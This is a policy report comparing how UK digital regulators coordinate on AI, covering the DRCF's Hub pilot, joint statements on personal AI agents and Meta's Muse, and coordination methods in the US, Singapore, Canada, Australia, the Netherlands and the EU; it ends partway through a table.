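The best evidence on voluntary coordination comes from the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. It offered free, informal advice to organisations developing AI or other digital products. To qualify, a product had to be innovative, offer some benefit to the public or the economy, and raise questions for at least two DRCF members. A company whose question concerned only the MHRA and the ICO would not have qualified, because the MHRA is not a DRCF member.

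The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the forum received 30 applications. It gave full responses to nine organisations and partial help to another 11. The other ten did not meet the criteria or could not proceed for reasons such as the applicant losing touch. Most applications came from small or very small businesses and concerned AI. The DRCF also published eight anonymised case studies so that other companies could use the advice.

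The target was to answer applications within eight weeks (56 days). Accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, so the fastest took about two-thirds longer than the target and the slowest took three times as long.

The pilot cost £1,269,248, which is about £63,000 for each of the 20 organisations it helped:

| | Cost | Cost per organisation helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-up, November 2023 to March 2024 | £256,009 | £12,800 |
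| Resourcing during the pilot year | £803,498 | £40,175 |
| Marketing, video, evaluation, website, events and travel | £209,741 | £10,487 |
| Total | £1,269,248 | £63,462 |

Dividing the total by the nine full responses gives about £141,000 each, but this ignores the partial help. Both figures are a poor guide to what a permanent service would cost. A fifth of the money went on setting up the pilot, and some of the rest paid for an evaluation and website changes that the DRCF would not need to repeat every year. The staff were also still learning to write joint advice and would probably have become faster with practice. The fixed costs were spread over very few users because the Hub was new and little known.

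Suppose a busier service helped 60 organisations a year and spent the same on marketing and other extras. As a rough estimate, helping each organisation would cost about £17,000 if the existing staff could handle all 60, or about £44,000 if staff costs rose in line with the number of organisations. The true figure would probably lie between these, and it would still be high for non-binding advice unless other companies could use the answers too.

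The benefits are harder to measure. The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services (CSES), which the DRCF hired to evaluate the pilot, found that users understood their obligations better, felt more confident and saved time and money. One applicant said that without the Hub it would have launched in the UK unaware of which rules existed. Another organisation made the UK a priority market after getting the Hub's advice. These accounts are encouraging but come from a small group that chose to apply, and the DRCF's report doesn't compare them with similar companies that had no help.

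A marketing campaign drew 3.1 million views on LinkedIn and nearly tripled web searches for the Hub. Applications increased, but there were still only 30 in the year. Perhaps few companies have questions that involve more than one regulator. Another explanation, suggested by the evaluation, is that some applicants didn't know the rules well enough to know what to ask. A small company may not discover that the ICO and the FCA both regulate its product until one of them contacts it.

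### Why the answers took so long

Some of the delay arose because staff had to arrange meetings with applicants and help them work out their questions, and in some cases because a regulator was still developing its policy on the subject. These causes had little to do with the number of regulators.

The DRCF's structure caused the rest of the delay. One regulator led each response, but every regulator involved had to approve the text through its own procedure. If three regulators each needed two weeks and took turns, approval would take six weeks. If the third then changed the text, the other two might have to approve it again.

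The regulators also differed in how much risk they would accept when giving informal advice. Such advice does not bind a regulator, but a company that followed it would cite it if the regulator later took action. A regulator with long experience of advising start-ups may accept wording that another regulator's lawyers want to remove. The DRCF said these attitudes were difficult to align, but it found that staff became more comfortable showing each other early drafts, which exposed disagreements sooner.

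Senior support seems to have prevented worse delays. Directors from the four regulators met as a board every fortnight and could settle problems quickly. Still, the DRCF acknowledged that it had not yet achieved its ambition of giving fully cohesive responses. Each accepted applicant received a response on every issue on which the regulators could offer a position. If they could not agree on a point, the easiest solution was to leave it out.

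The main weakness of coordination by consent is probably that a company may wait a long time for advice that omits the hardest question. Contradictory advice is unlikely, because the regulators have to approve each other's drafts.

CSES recommended keeping the Hub and expanding it modestly. It suggested a simpler application form, tools to help applicants write their questions, and plainer language in the answers. It also recommended that the DRCF sort questions by topic and complexity, which should help a company with an easy question avoid a five-month wait. CSES also suggested making the eight-week limit more flexible, which would better reflect how long complex cases take but wouldn't speed up the answers. None of the recommendations that the DRCF listed would remove the need for every regulator to approve the text.

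That approval is worth keeping because the FCA cannot promise how the ICO will interpret data protection law, and a faster answer without the ICO's agreement could mislead the company. The regulators could save time by agreeing standard wording for common questions in advance and reserving full approval for new ones.

### The Hub's successor and the digital library

CSES thought a mixture of individual advice and work on broader themes would give the best value. The DRCF then launched the Thematic Innovation Hub, whose first theme was AI agents. Sarah Meyers, who leads the forum's work on innovation, said at the launch that companies' experiences would help show where they most needed regulatory clarity (DRCF).

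The new approach can reach far more companies, since one explanation of how the rules apply to agents can serve hundreds of them, but it is less useful to a company with an unusual product. The DRCF still planned to offer some informal advice, but to put more emphasis on webinars and "sprints", short periods when regulators and companies work on one problem.

The first theme has produced several documents. UK Finance, which represents banks, replied to the DRCF's call for views in autumn 2025. Its *Response to call for views* (2025) complained that the lack of a consistent definition of "agentic AI" made it hard for firms to classify risks and discuss them with regulators. Companies also told the DRCF that agents act faster than people can check them and that it is unclear who is liable for an agent's decisions.

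The DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026 to inform debate, so companies couldn't treat it as joint guidance on what to do. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes how a single agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at the same time, which exposes gaps in sector-based regulation. In April, firms were still calling for coordination between regulators and for rules that depend on how autonomous an agent is, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

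The other new tool is a digital library. In July 2025 the DRCF (2025) announced that it would develop the library with the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, to give companies "one-stop" access to digital policy and regulation. This should help small companies in particular, because they often don't know which regulators to look up. But a lender could find both the ICO's deadline for reviewing decisions and the FCA's deadline for complaints there and still have to work out how the two fit together.

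The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* goes further and asks for a single, clear and authoritative source of guidance from all the regulators. It also notes that smaller firms and new entrants find it harder to get regulators' attention. A library could become such a source if the regulators wrote joint explanations for it as well as collecting their existing pages. They would then face the same approval problem as the Hub, but only once for each subject.

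### The health service's version

Healthcare has its own shared service, the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which opened fully in 2023. Four bodies run it together:

- The Health Research Authority approves research involving patients or their data.
- The MHRA regulates the product if it is a medical device.
- The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on whether a technology works well enough to justify its cost to the NHS.
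- The Care Quality Commission checks the hospitals and clinics that use it.

The service puts their requirements on one website, with separate guidance for developers and adopters of technology. This suits health better than it would suit the DRCF, because the four bodies mostly deal with different stages of a product's life. The maker of a tool that reads referral letters needs approval to study patient records, then evidence for the MHRA, then a case for the NHS to buy the tool. So the four bodies can publish one description of the steps for all companies. The DRCF's members often regulate the same act at the same time. If an AI agent uses a customer's data to recommend a loan, the ICO, the FCA and the CMA could all have reason to examine the recommendation, and a list of steps won't show how their duties combine.

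It is hard to tell which service gives better value, because the DRCF published its costs and response times but there seems to be no equivalent public evaluation of the health service.

Joining the two services would bring together the MHRA, which is a partner only in the health service, and the ICO, which is a partner only in the DRCF. This would fill a gap for makers of medical software, who regularly deal with both regulators.

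### Personal AI agents in autumn 2026

Personal AI agents gave the DRCF's four members a chance to act together before a product became common. On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use agents. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) quotes the statement's main principle, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

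On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the AI minister (DRCF, 2026). According to KBY Technologies, which relied on two published accounts of the letter, the regulators expect firms to check whether they need authorisation, assess the risks and put safeguards in place before launch. Firms should also deal with fraud, misleading recommendations and any sharing of personal data that users wouldn't expect. They should keep users in control and assess later changes to the product against the same requirements. Banks and telecoms companies keep their own duties to customers who use agents.

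These documents usefully establish that a company cannot excuse a breach by blaming its agent or wait for a new AI law before complying. They also make clear that it has to consider all four regulators' concerns before launch, which would have been easy to overlook if each regulator had published its own statement.

They leave harder questions open. The general principle doesn't settle how the company that deployed an agent, the seller and the customer's bank should divide the loss from a mistaken purchase, or where general information becomes regulated financial advice. Because the MHRA didn't sign, a provider whose agent discusses symptoms has to look elsewhere for the MHRA's view.

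In the letter, the regulators also complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Some firms had approached regulators early and constructively, but the complaint suggests that others had been late or selective, perhaps talking to the ICO about privacy without asking the FCA about payments.

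A second limit on voluntary coordination is that the DRCF cannot make a company speak to all the regulators before launch, even if they agree among themselves. The regulators could offer a single point of contact, so that a company that approached one would automatically reach the others. They would need the company's permission or a legal basis to share confidential information, but the company would no longer have to decide whose rules might apply. A legal duty to notify the regulators would be stronger, but only Parliament could impose it.

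Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, criticised ministers for having no published position of their own on agents that use public services. If an agent applied for benefits on someone's behalf and entered the wrong income, the department that runs the benefit would have to decide whether to deal with the agent and how the person could correct the mistake. The DRCF's members can't make those decisions.

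### The launch of Muse

Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, eight days after the letter. The ICO, the CMA and the FCA all published statements within hours, according to *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026). Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said the ICO had told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, ICO, 2026). The FCA published its page on AI agents the same day and urged technology firms whose agents provide regulated services to engage with regulators (*Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight*, The News International, 2026).

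The timing suggests that the regulators had prepared together, and their messages are consistent. But each spoke about its own law, and the only practical arrangement they announced with Meta was a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO. The scheme will let the ICO examine the technology, users' experience and their feedback as Muse develops.

Those reports might show, for example, that Muse often misinterprets spending limits. This would matter to the FCA if Muse makes payments, and to the CMA if Meta's advertising promises that users stay in control. The ICO could tell both regulators, within the legal limits on disclosure. A joint scheme in which Meta reported to all the relevant regulators would have tested the DRCF better. The existing scheme does show that a regulator can get useful access without compulsion, at least from a company that wants a smooth launch.

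### What independent researchers found

Outside research on the DRCF is mostly favourable. Philip Schlesinger and Martin Kretschmer of the University of Glasgow interviewed people in depth and worked with the forum's staff. In *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, they call the forum a "notable innovatory model" and conclude that statutory agencies can work across their boundaries and pool their knowledge. They think regulators working separately are no longer adequate for digital markets. Several other countries have adopted similar forums.

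The researchers had unusual access, which they attribute partly to a long relationship with regulators and their informants' trust. This makes their work good evidence of how the regulators cooperate in private. It is weaker evidence of results, because a bank or a device maker is better placed than people inside a forum to judge whether the guidance it receives is consistent.

Schlesinger and Kretschmer's conclusion fits the other evidence on how the regulators share knowledge. There is less evidence that they have aligned their interpretations. The four members have agreed that existing law applies to AI agents and that deployers remain responsible, but none had to change its interpretation of the law to do so. They have published no shared standard for more specific matters, such as a common record of bias tests or a refusal letter that would satisfy both the ICO and the FCA.

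The regulators may resolve most disagreements privately, without companies hearing of them. The rarity of open conflict supports this, as does the firms' satisfaction with the financial framework in Mills's review. But open conflict could also be rare because the regulators avoid subjects on which they would disagree. The Hub's experience makes it plausible that at least some guidance is missing for this reason.

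### The Mills Review's proposals on coordination

Mills recommended stronger cooperation agreements between the FCA and authorities such as the CMA, but did not propose a body that could direct the regulators. The agreements would be most useful for general-purpose assistants outside the FCA's perimeter. A good agreement could settle in advance which regulator investigates, what evidence the FCA hands over and how quickly the CMA decides whether to take the case.

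The CMA could still decline. It covers the whole economy, and it might give bad pension advice affecting a few thousand people a lower priority than a misleading practice affecting millions of shoppers. An agreement can require the CMA to explain that decision to the FCA, but not to change it.

Mills's proposal to give sector regulators direct powers under consumer law would avoid this problem, because the FCA could act against the provider without waiting for the CMA. It would need legislation, and it would create a new overlap in which the two regulators could interpret the same law differently for the same assistant. They would need to agree on who acts first and whose guidance the provider should follow. The FCA could at least negotiate from a stronger position, since it could act alone if the CMA did not.

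## Coordination methods that have worked in other countries and fields

Mills's proposal on consumer law would give the FCA and the CMA the same powers over the same firms. The two regulators already share powers under competition law, where they follow rules on which of them takes a case. Governments elsewhere have tried other methods, such as having several agencies issue one text or dividing products among them.

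Good evidence that a coordination method has worked is a result that a firm or the public would notice, such as one text replacing several, a settled conflict, a closed gap, or a faster answer. Regular meetings and good relations don't show that a method has worked.

### One text from several regulators

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the state-chartered ones. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, which is also the subject of the PRA's SS1/23.

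The 2011 guidance relied on "effective challenge", meaning that people who understood a model but had not built it were to question it, with enough authority to get it changed. Suppose a bank's model predicted that 2% of new borrowers would default. Validators would check that the theory and data behind the model made sense, monitor whether it still worked as the bank's customers changed, and later compare the 2% with the share who defaulted.

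A banking group with subsidiaries under both agencies could therefore use one validation standard. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the guidance. But the FDIC adopted it only in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), so the joint text did not cover FDIC-supervised banks for its first six years. There seems to be no public estimate of how much duplicated work the guidance saved.

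The three agencies jointly replaced the text on 17 April 2026 (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The new version is lighter. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC says a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. SS1/23 isn't a rule either, but supervisors give it more weight.

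The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to cover. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates. A program that gives a loan applicant a credit score fits that definition, but a chatbot that discusses the loan with the applicant does not. An opinion piece in American Banker complained that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves. In April the agencies planned to ask banks "in the near future" for information about their use of AI, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

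The three American agencies therefore share a text that does not cover generative AI. The DRCF's Hub also tended to leave out points on which its members had not agreed a position, though nothing suggests that the American agencies disagreed about generative AI.

All three agencies want banks to stay sound, which made coordination easier for them than it is for regulators with different aims, such as the FCA and the ICO. The closest example for those two comes from Ontario, where the privacy regulator and the human rights commission issued joint principles for AI on 21 January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI*, the two bodies adopted a single definition of an AI system and will use the non-binding principles when they assess whether an organisation meets its privacy and human rights obligations. An employer that screens job applicants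 with AI can therefore find both regulators' expectations about personal data and discrimination in one place.

In October, privacy regulators from across Canada called for laws to ensure that AI in healthcare is valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy, transparent, accountable and supportive of human rights. Their resolution, published by British Columbia's privacy regulator (OIPC BC, 2026), uses the same six principles as Ontario's text. But headings like these are easier to agree on than a test for when a hiring model discriminates, and the Ontario text is too new to tell whether the two regulators will apply it consistently.

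### Dividing products among agencies

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. Companies had begun to change the genes of plants, animals and microbes, and the government had to decide whether this needed a new law. It concluded that existing agencies could manage the risks under existing statutes, and the British government reached much the same conclusion about AI in 2023.

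The framework divided the work mainly by what a product was for. The Department of Agriculture would check whether an altered plant could harm other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate food and drugs. If more than one agency was responsible for a product, the framework named one to lead.

Maize that produces its own insecticide shows how the framework was meant to work. The Department of Agriculture reviews the plant, the EPA reviews the insecticide inside it, and the FDA reviews the food made from it. The developer has to deal with three agencies, but it knows this from the start, and each agency answers a separate question. American farmers now grow such maize on more than 80% of their maize land, so the framework has at least allowed ordinary products to reach the market.

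It worked less well when the company Oxitec altered the genes of male mosquitoes so that their offspring would die young, which would shrink the wild population and reduce the spread of disease. The FDA took charge because American law treats a substance that changes an animal's body as a drug for that animal, and the agency applied this definition to the altered genes. The definition fit poorly, since nobody was trying to improve the mosquitoes' health. Killing insects is normally the purpose of a pesticide, and the EPA regulates pesticides.

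In August 2016 the FDA concluded that Oxitec's proposed mosquito trial in Florida would not significantly affect the environment. In October 2017 it announced that the EPA would regulate mosquitoes intended to reduce mosquito populations. Oxitec applied to the EPA with a newer strain, received a permit in May 2020 and released its first mosquitoes in Florida in spring 2021. The transfer settled which agency was responsible, but it came 31 years after the framework began. Oxitec's change of product and opposition from many local residents also delayed the trial.

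Dividing responsibility by product can also leave gaps. The Department of Agriculture regulated altered plants under a law on plant pests. In 2011 it decided it could not regulate a weedkiller-resistant lawn grass under that law, because the developer had not used any genetic material from a pest. A similar grass made with a pest's genes would have needed the department's permission. The department rewrote its rules in 2020, but a federal court struck down the new version in December 2024.

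A third weakness is that approving a product for only one use does not always keep it out of others. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a type of insecticide-producing maize, for animal feed but not for human food, because it had not ruled out the risk of allergies. Farmers and mills failed to keep StarLink separate from other maize, and in September 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists later found no evidence that StarLink had caused the allergic reactions people reported.

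Switching a general-purpose model from one use to another is far easier than switching maize. The woman's assistant discussed pensions and then chest pain in one conversation. Dividing products between the FCA and the MHRA works much better for a mortgage tool or a tumour detector than for her assistant.

### Sharing powers under UK competition law

Eight British sector regulators, including the FCA and Ofcom, share with the CMA the power to enforce competition law in their industries. All of them apply the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits anti-competitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position.

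In the UK, regulations made in 2014 prevent the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the sector regulators that share its competition powers from pursuing the same case at once. The regulators first try to agree on which is better placed to act, and if they can't, the CMA decides. The CMA can also take over a case from a sector regulator in some circumstances. Sector regulators must consider whether competition law would be more appropriate before they use certain powers of their own, and ministers can remove a regulator's competition powers. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has no equivalent rules.

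A payments case shows the benefit of coordination. Commercial variable recurring payments let customers give a company continuing permission to take varying amounts from their bank accounts. Payment companies were developing a central system for setting the fees, and the FCA, the Payment Systems Regulator or the CMA could have investigated if it thought competitors were fixing prices.

In January 2026 the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator announced that they would not prioritise an investigation at that stage. The CMA said it did not intend to take a different position. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) explains that the CMA started from the view that the other two were better placed, because they knew the sector, led work on open banking and had dealt closely with the industry on the fees. The companies therefore had one published position from three regulators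 before the system was in place.

The same report gives the number of cases in the regulated sectors, whichever regulator handled them:

| Year to 31 March | Open at start | Launched | Ended with a finding that the law was broken | Ended with commitments | Closed without full resolution | Open at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2021 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
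| 2022 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 2023 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2024 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Over the seven years the regulators launched 24 cases, fewer than four a year across finance, energy, water, communications, transport and other regulated sectors. They closed 25, about two-thirds of them with either a finding that a company had broken the law (nine) or commitments to change its behaviour (eight). In the last of these years only two of the eight sector regulators, the FCA and the energy regulator Ofgem, used their enforcement powers. It is unclear from these figures whether there were few cases because companies were obeying the law or because the regulators preferred other work.

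The investigations are also slow. Rules on which regulator takes a case prevent duplicate investigations, but they don't shorten the one that goes ahead. Ofgem took 21 months to accept commitments from a gas network about connections to its pipes. The CMA opened its investigation into Google's advertising technology in May 2022 and had not finished by March 2026.

Handing work from one regulator to another can also be slow. Ofcom studied the cloud computing market and referred it to the CMA in October 2023. The CMA's inquiry group concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, and recommended that the CMA's board consider using separate powers over digital markets. In March 2026, 29 months after the referral, the board decided on steps that included investigating Microsoft's business software and continuing talks with both companies.

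The CMA describes cooperation between the regulators as effective, but it leads the arrangements it is assessing. The cases and the payments decision are better evidence, and they suggest that the method works largely because every regulator applies the same statute. The FCA and the CMA can assign a case to whichever of them is better placed because either could reach a valid decision. The FCA and the ICO cannot do this with a case about a refused loan, since an FCA decision about the customer's treatment doesn't settle whether the lender complied with data protection law.

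The method would suit Mills's proposal much better. If the FCA had the CMA's consumer law powers, the FCA could take the case of an assistant that misled people about pensions, and the CMA could confirm that it had no plans to act separately. The CMA could still handle a complaint about the same assistant's broadband recommendations.

### A common toolkit in Singapore

Singapore's data protection and media authorities published a Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. The framework is voluntary and covers every sector. It gives organisations guidance on assigning responsibility for AI, deciding how much human involvement each use needs, managing data and models, and communicating with the people affected.

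An organisation decides how much human involvement to require by considering how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. An online shop might let software recommend shoes without review, while a hospital would want a clinician to approve each drug dose. Sectors can use the same method and reach different results, which is roughly what the British government hopes to achieve with its five principles.

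The financial sector's own principles predate the common framework. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, as Linklaters notes. Two of the fairness principles are that AI decisions should not systematically disadvantage a group unless the firm can justify it, and that firms should be able to justify using personal attributes, such as age, as inputs.

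MAS then worked with banks and other companies on ways to apply these principles. In March 2026 it published a toolkit, written by an industry consortium, that includes a detailed handbook. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) reports that the toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents.

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, and firms to manage those risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to how they use it. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) emphasises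 that firms remain accountable for AI that a third party develops, operates or provides.

Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists 7 October 2028 as the date for the expectations on firms' capabilities and on controls throughout a system's life. The full guidelines will apply almost ten years after the first principles. That is slow, but firms had time to test methods before MAS began to supervise them against the guidelines. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 whether it needs more guidance on agents.

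In healthcare, the ministry of health, the medical device regulator and the public health system's technology agency issued joint guidelines in October 2021. Their principles draw on the common framework and add a focus on patients. The guidelines give separate advice to AI developers and to the hospitals and clinics that use AI, as Britain's AI and Digital Regulations Service does.

Singapore has produced one text for finance and another for healthcare, both compatible with the common framework. The financial text covers generative AI and agents, which the American guidance leaves out. Coordination was easier partly because MAS does the work that Britain divides between the FCA and the Bank of England, so fewer regulators had to agree. According to Tan, MAS reported "strong support" for its approach in the consultation, which shows that firms found the proposals acceptable but not that they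 made AI safer. Published cases in which the common framework settled a disagreement between two regulators are also hard to find.

### Principles agreed across borders

A company that makes a tumour detector often wants to sell it in several countries, and each country's regulator has to judge whether the detector will find tumours in the patients it is meant for. In October 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices.

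One principle is that developers should keep a model's training data separate from its test data. If one scan of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease and appear more accurate than it is. Another principle is to test how well the clinician and the device perform together. A detector that finds 95% of tumours when tested alone may add little if it raises so many false alarms that radiologists learn to ignore it.

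The three regulators later agreed on the principles for planned changes and transparency that the MHRA now uses. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include regulators from the EU, Japan, China and Brazil, published its own version of the ten principles. A developer can therefore use much the same list in most large markets.

The list hasn't made the countries' laws the same. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device, which lets the manufacturer make those changes without a new application. The British principles give manufacturers no such exemption. A company that retrains its detector every year could therefore release the new version sooner in the United States than in Britain, even though both regulators agree on how to plan and test the change.

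The two countries' requirements differ but do not conflict, because the manufacturer can comply with both by selling the old version in Britain for longer. The delay may make British patients wait for a better detector, or it may protect them from a worse one. There is no good evidence yet on which happens more often, or on whether the principles have made approvals faster.

In a report dated 12 January 2026, the International Regulatory Strategy Group (IRSG) compared countries' approaches to AI in finance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, most countries draw on the same international principles, including transparency, safety and accountability, but apply them very differently. For example, the UK focuses on outcomes, while the EU has more prescriptive rules. The IRSG recommended aligning existing frameworks instead of writing a global rulebook for AI.

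The City of London Corporation and TheCityUK sponsor the IRSG, which represents the financial industry. Its members would gain from fewer new rules, so its recommendation deserves more caution than its comparison. Other evidence supports the comparison. Suppose a bank uses one chatbot to summarise customers' letters in London, New York and Singapore. All three countries would probably agree that the bank should be accountable for the summaries, but the PRA's definition of a model includes the chatbot, the American guidance excludes it, and Singapore's guidelines will apply to it from October 2027. CRA, a consultancy that advises banks on these rules, also thinks national approaches to model and AI risk are moving further apart.

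### Forums in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands

Canada's counterpart to the DRCF, the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum, began in June 2023 with the competition, privacy and communications regulators, and the Copyright Board joined in August 2024. Under the terms of reference in Competition Bureau Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*, participation is voluntary and the forum's work is not intended to bind members. The heads of the four bodies meet once or twice a year, and a working group aims to meet quarterly. The secretariat is one employee from the body holding the chair, while the DRCF has about 20 full-time staff.

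AI was an early priority for the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum. Staff told IAPP in 2024 that they wanted to establish a common definition, raise awareness of how AI could complicate the members' work and consider underlying principles for regulating it. In September 2025 the forum published a paper on synthetic media, such as AI-generated video. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum released paper on synthetic media in digital landscape*, the paper covers copyright, deceptive marketing, privacy and broadcasting, which fall under the four members' separate laws.

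In 2026, the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum published a joint paper, *Canadian Regulatory Perspectives on Principles Informing the Development and Use of AI*, on the principles staff had begun working on in the forum's first year (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*). Under the forum's terms of reference, the paper can't commit the Privacy Commissioner or the Competition Bureau to a particular interpretation of their laws. Ontario's two regulators went further by agreeing to use their own principles when they assess organisations.

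The forum also discussed AI with businesses and others at a public workshop on 21 May, announced in CRTC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum hosting interactive workshop* (2026). The workshop covered competition, privacy, copyright and communications law. Canada's banking and medical device regulators are not members of the forum, so the workshop would have covered only part of a bank's or device maker's obligations.

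Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum has brought together the competition, communications, privacy and online safety regulators since March 2022, but it includes no financial or medical regulator. Its members have published joint papers on algorithms, on large language models and on models that handle images and sound as well as text. The papers help members understand the technology, and they explain how each member's law might apply to it. The forum makes no decisions and does not change its members' powers.

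The Dutch forum, which began in October 2021, is closer to the DRCF because it includes the financial conduct regulator as well as those for competition, data protection and the media. Since January 2023, a department of the Dutch data protection authority has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms, with its own budget. It publishes regular reports on AI risks across sectors. It can't direct other regulators, but a risk that none of them covers is more likely to appear in a report.

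The Dutch department can identify gaps, but it depends on other regulators or the legislature to close them. EU procedures for agreeing on how to interpret the law also limit how much Dutch regulators can settle among themselves.

These forums belong to an international network that, according to Canada Regulatory Review, brings together forums of competition, communications, privacy and consumer regulators. The network makes it easier for forums to copy each other's ideas, weak ones as well as good ones. Like the DRCF, the Canadian and Australian forums have no way to settle a dispute. Neither seems to have tried anything like the DRCF's Hub for individual companies, so there is less evidence about whether they help firms than there is about the DRCF.

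### Ranking the methods

The ranking below puts the most weight on results that outsiders can check.

| Rank | Method | Best evidence | Main weakness | What it needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Joint text (US bank regulators) | Two agencies used one text from 2011 and a third joined in 2017; all three replaced it together in 2026 | Leaves out generative AI and agents | A shared aim and a willingness to revise the text together |
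| 2 | Shared powers (UK competition law) | One position from three regulators on recurring payments; 17 of 25 closed cases produced a result | Few cases, and slow ones | One statute and a regulator that decides who acts |
| 3 | Division of products (US biotechnology) | Decades of approvals for ordinary crops | The mosquito, the lawn grass and StarLink | Products with a stable use, and a way to move those that fit badly |
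| 4 | Principles agreed across borders (medical devices) | Three regulators' list became the basis for a much wider one | Countries still give the principles different legal effect | The same products and scientific questions in each country |
| 5 | Common toolkit (Singapore) | Compatible texts for finance and healthcare | The financial guidelines don't take effect until 2027 | Strong sector regulators and years of work with industry |
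| 6 | Voluntary forums (Canada, Australia, the Netherlands) | Joint papers and regular contact | No clear case of a settled conflict or a faster answer | Staff and continued goodwill |

The joint American text ranks first, narrowly ahead of competition law, because it more directly replaced several sets of expectations with one, which is what British firms ask of their regulators. It did so without a new statute or a body with power over the agencies. Competition law has seven years of published case numbers and a better procedure for disagreements, because the CMA can decide who acts.

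Singapore could move up the ranking once MAS has supervised firms under its guidelines for a few years. Its method may also be easier to copy than its fifth place suggests, because a sector regulator can turn common principles into detailed expectations without waiting for other regulators to agree. The British regulators have already done much of this separately. They would still need a shared text, as in the American example, on the subjects where their remits overlap, which are also where their aims differ most.

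## What the EU's single AI law has and has not made uniform

British regulators apply different statutes to AI, whereas regulators in all 27 EU member states share one, the AI Act. The Act has given providers of general-purpose models one set of duties and one enforcer, which Britain has not done. It has changed less for banks and device makers, which will have to comply with it as well as their existing laws. Most of its rules for them don't apply yet.

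The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk". Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants or pricing life insurance. Others are high-risk because they are products, such as some medical devices, that an outside body must assess before sale under the laws listed in Annex I, or because they help to keep such products safe.

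The Act imposes few duties on most other systems. For example, a bank's chatbot that only discusses loans, without assessing anyone's creditworthiness, must tell customers that it is AI. Banking, consumer and data protection law still govern most of what it does, as they do in Britain.

### Several enforcers for one law

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the other duties. The national financial supervisor is normally responsible for high-risk AI that a bank uses in its financial services. The national device authority is responsible for medical devices, while "notified bodies", the EU's equivalent of Britain's approved bodies, assess the devices before sale. Data protection authorities continue to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the UK GDPR is based.

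In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the AI Office solely responsible under the Act for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions including medical devices and financial institutions' own high-risk systems. The AI Office also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

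One model could therefore still lead to several supervisors:

| | Provider's own consumer assistant | Bank's credit-scoring tool | Device maker's tumour detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
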